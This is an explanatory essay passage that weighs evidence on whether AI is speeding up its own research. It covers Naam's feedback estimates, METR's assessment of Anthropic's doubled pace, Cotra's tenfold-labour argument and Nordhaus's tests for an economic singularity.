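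*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a "reproduction number", like the number of people each infected person infects. AI development could pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be very fast below it. A chart of AI capability therefore can't show which side of the threshold a company is on, and finding out requires measuring the separate links in the feedback loop.

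The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to estimate how strongly AI speeds up its own development, using figures that OpenAI had published. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) concludes that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be making the same mistake.

According to his figures, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Those numbers imply an exponent of about 0.1, so doubling the experiments would take more than a thousand times the tokens. But this result doesn't isolate what AI contributes. Researchers use tokens for many things besides running experiments, a shortage of chips would limit the number of experiments however good the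 AI was, and a count of experiments doesn't measure any improvement in their quality.

#### Do more AI researchers help?

Forecasts of runaway progress often involve millions of AI researchers working in parallel. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, so λ is almost 1.4. In a second essay, Naam compares such assumptions with experiments on teams of AI agents. The clearest results for larger teams show at best logarithmic returns, meaning that going from 10 agents to 100 adds no more than going from 1 to 10. If research in general worked this way, the feedback would eventually weaken for any β above zero, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of A.

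Naam's evidence mostly concerns many agents working on the same hard problem. He accepts that twice as many agents can do twice as much on independent jobs, and an AI company has many small problems to work through. His argument therefore matters most if further progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which persistence achieves a lot. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but this doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed.

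#### More money or better AI?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, according to Noahpinion's summary of their work. They also estimated a model of how AI feeds back into its own development, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam reports that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, but left open how much of it came from AI.

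Spending can be part of a feedback loop too, since better AI brings in revenue to buy more chips. But total revenue can grow faster without this loop getting stronger. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, total revenue would have grown faster even if neither company's growth rate had increased.

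#### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Some algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, which also complicates estimates of r. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains why in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Companies have been increasing training compute while they improve their algorithms, so part of the measured algorithmic gain comes from the larger runs. If AI improved its own software on a fixed number of chips, that part would disappear, and r would be lower than past data suggest.

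His invented example shows how to correct for this. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 operations, the old algorithms might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, which would make the new ones 2.5 times as efficient.

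Davidson thinks this effect is small if companies compare each new model with the one just before it, which he guesses they do. But in his example, the correction lowers the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. That would reduce an estimate of 1.2, which implies acceleration, to 0.9, which implies slowdown. The true size of the correction is unknown, and he asks AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

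### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic shared test results for unreleased models, records of training compute and its own analyses of how much AI was helping.

On 5 November, METR published its assessment that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

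METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assisted them and made few fully independent contributions. METR also did not expect a shortage of chips, data or algorithmic ideas to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times.

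The result surprised people who took diminishing returns seriously. METR explains that a large speed-up would normally require a remarkable increase in other inputs, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on training compute. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

#### What Anthropic had said before

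Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from numbers in that version. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

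In September Anthropic still did not claim a sustained doubling. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanied the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, as thezvi notes. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the rise between these figures doesn't mean that research sped up that much within weeks.

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a sustained doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A measurement with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show when a company reaches 2.

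#### Other explanations

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that his company's redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he says publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research.

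In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson lists other possible explanations for the result. Progress may have jumped only once, developers may have trained their models to do well on the tests, or they may have shifted training compute to reinforcement learning. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule out the last explanation, because a company can make that shift without increasing its total training compute any faster. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's gain on public tests came from catching up with its rivals.

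The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived. In this version, the index rises 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before it. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than without the jump, and the jump itself may come from the size of the models rather than from AI's help with research.

Even a real and lasting doubling of the pace of progress would not show that the feedback can sustain itself. If the loop's strength, G, is below 1, each improvement leads to a further gain of G, then G², and so on, which multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − G) in total. A steady doubling therefore requires a G of only 0.5, well below the self-sustaining threshold of 1, though far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Naam's estimate implies. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up gives a G of 0.23 to 0.67. But this calculation assumes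 that the speed-up has stopped growing. If G were above 1, the pace would also double at some point and then keep rising, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. Another year of data would help distinguish the two cases, because the pace should level off if G is below 1 and keep rising if it is above 1.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the doubled pace implies that researchers' work has sped up by a factor of about ten. She derives this estimate in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

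First, capability depends on effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. If growth in training compute does not speed up, all of the acceleration must come from better algorithms, so they must improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

Second, better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, with exponents of one half, and the amount of experiments stays fixed, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times would therefore need 4 to 9 times as much labour.

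Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra suggests that after several months, labour may need to increase about tenfold. She means the equivalent of everyone thinking, reading and typing ten times faster, rather than each researcher having a team of ten.

The table shows what happens when these assumptions change. In the first row, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before, which doubles the overall pace if algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. Each later row changes one thing. The last two rows also assume that algorithms used to improve threefold a year.

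| Assumption | Implied increase in labour |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, labour and experiments count equally | 6-fold |
| AI caused only 80% of the acceleration | 5-fold |
| The overall pace rose only 1.3-fold | 2-fold |
| The overall pace rose 3-fold | 16-fold |
| Algorithms supplied only 41% of earlier growth, as Epoch AI's figures imply | 12-fold |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 21-fold |
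| The faster pace has lasted half a year, with β = 0.3 | 10-fold |
| The faster pace has lasted half a year, with β = 1 | 32-fold |

Ten is a reasonable middle value, but the range is very wide, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. The last two rows matter most for what happens next. A figure near ten fits a low β, and at β = 0.3 the condition a > β holds, so the acceleration would reinforce itself. If β is 1, the condition fails, and researchers would already have to be working about 32 times as fast. If that is implausible, either AI research is getting harder only slowly, or AI's help caused less of the measured acceleration than METR thinks.

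Cotra notes that a factor of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noted that people judge such effects poorly.

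A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reach while people remain involved. If a project used to take 100 hours and AI does 90 of them instantly, the ten hours of human work that remain limit the speed-up to tenfold. Researchers would therefore have to plan the work, check the results and repair failures in at most a tenth of the time the whole project used to take. That is possible if AI also helps with those tasks, but the finding that AI at Anthropic mostly assists gives some reason to doubt it.

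Cotra argues from the tenfold figure that the acceleration could compound extremely quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the feedback from better AI speeds up research more than rising difficulty slows it down, which one year of doubled progress can't establish.

### Would national statistics show it?

Nordhaus, who had measured the long-run cost of computing, also looked for signs of runaway growth in the economy as a whole. He published the results in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which appeared as a working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021. His tests depend on whether computing can easily replace other goods and other inputs to production.

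If businesses and households buy more than twice as much computing when its price halves, computing will take up a growing share of their spending, and the economy's growth rate will move closer to computing's. Suppose computing makes up 5% of the economy and grows 20% a year, while everything else grows 1.5%. Total growth is about 2.4%. If computing's share rises to half, total growth reaches almost 11%. But if people buy less than twice as much when the price halves, computing's share shrinks, and so does its contribution to growth.

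Nordhaus therefore checked whether productivity growth was accelerating, whether capital was receiving a larger share of national income, and whether information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock, among other signs. Most of the tests indicated that no singularity was approaching. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were moving towards one, but so slowly that it would still be many decades away. His data predate ChatGPT's release in 2022, so they can't show whether AI has changed these trends since then.

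New data might not answer the question quickly either. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that national growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4–5% more reasonable, because economic growth follows new technology with long and variable delays. If they are right, growth figures could look ordinary even while AI companies make very rapid progress internally.

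On Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests a narrower test. He argues that if AI made programmers much more productive, their total pay should have risen, and it has not noticeably done so. This would be good evidence against a large productivity gain if AI mainly helped programmers and made companies want more of their work. But if AI mostly replaced programmers, their total pay could stay level or fall while software output rose.
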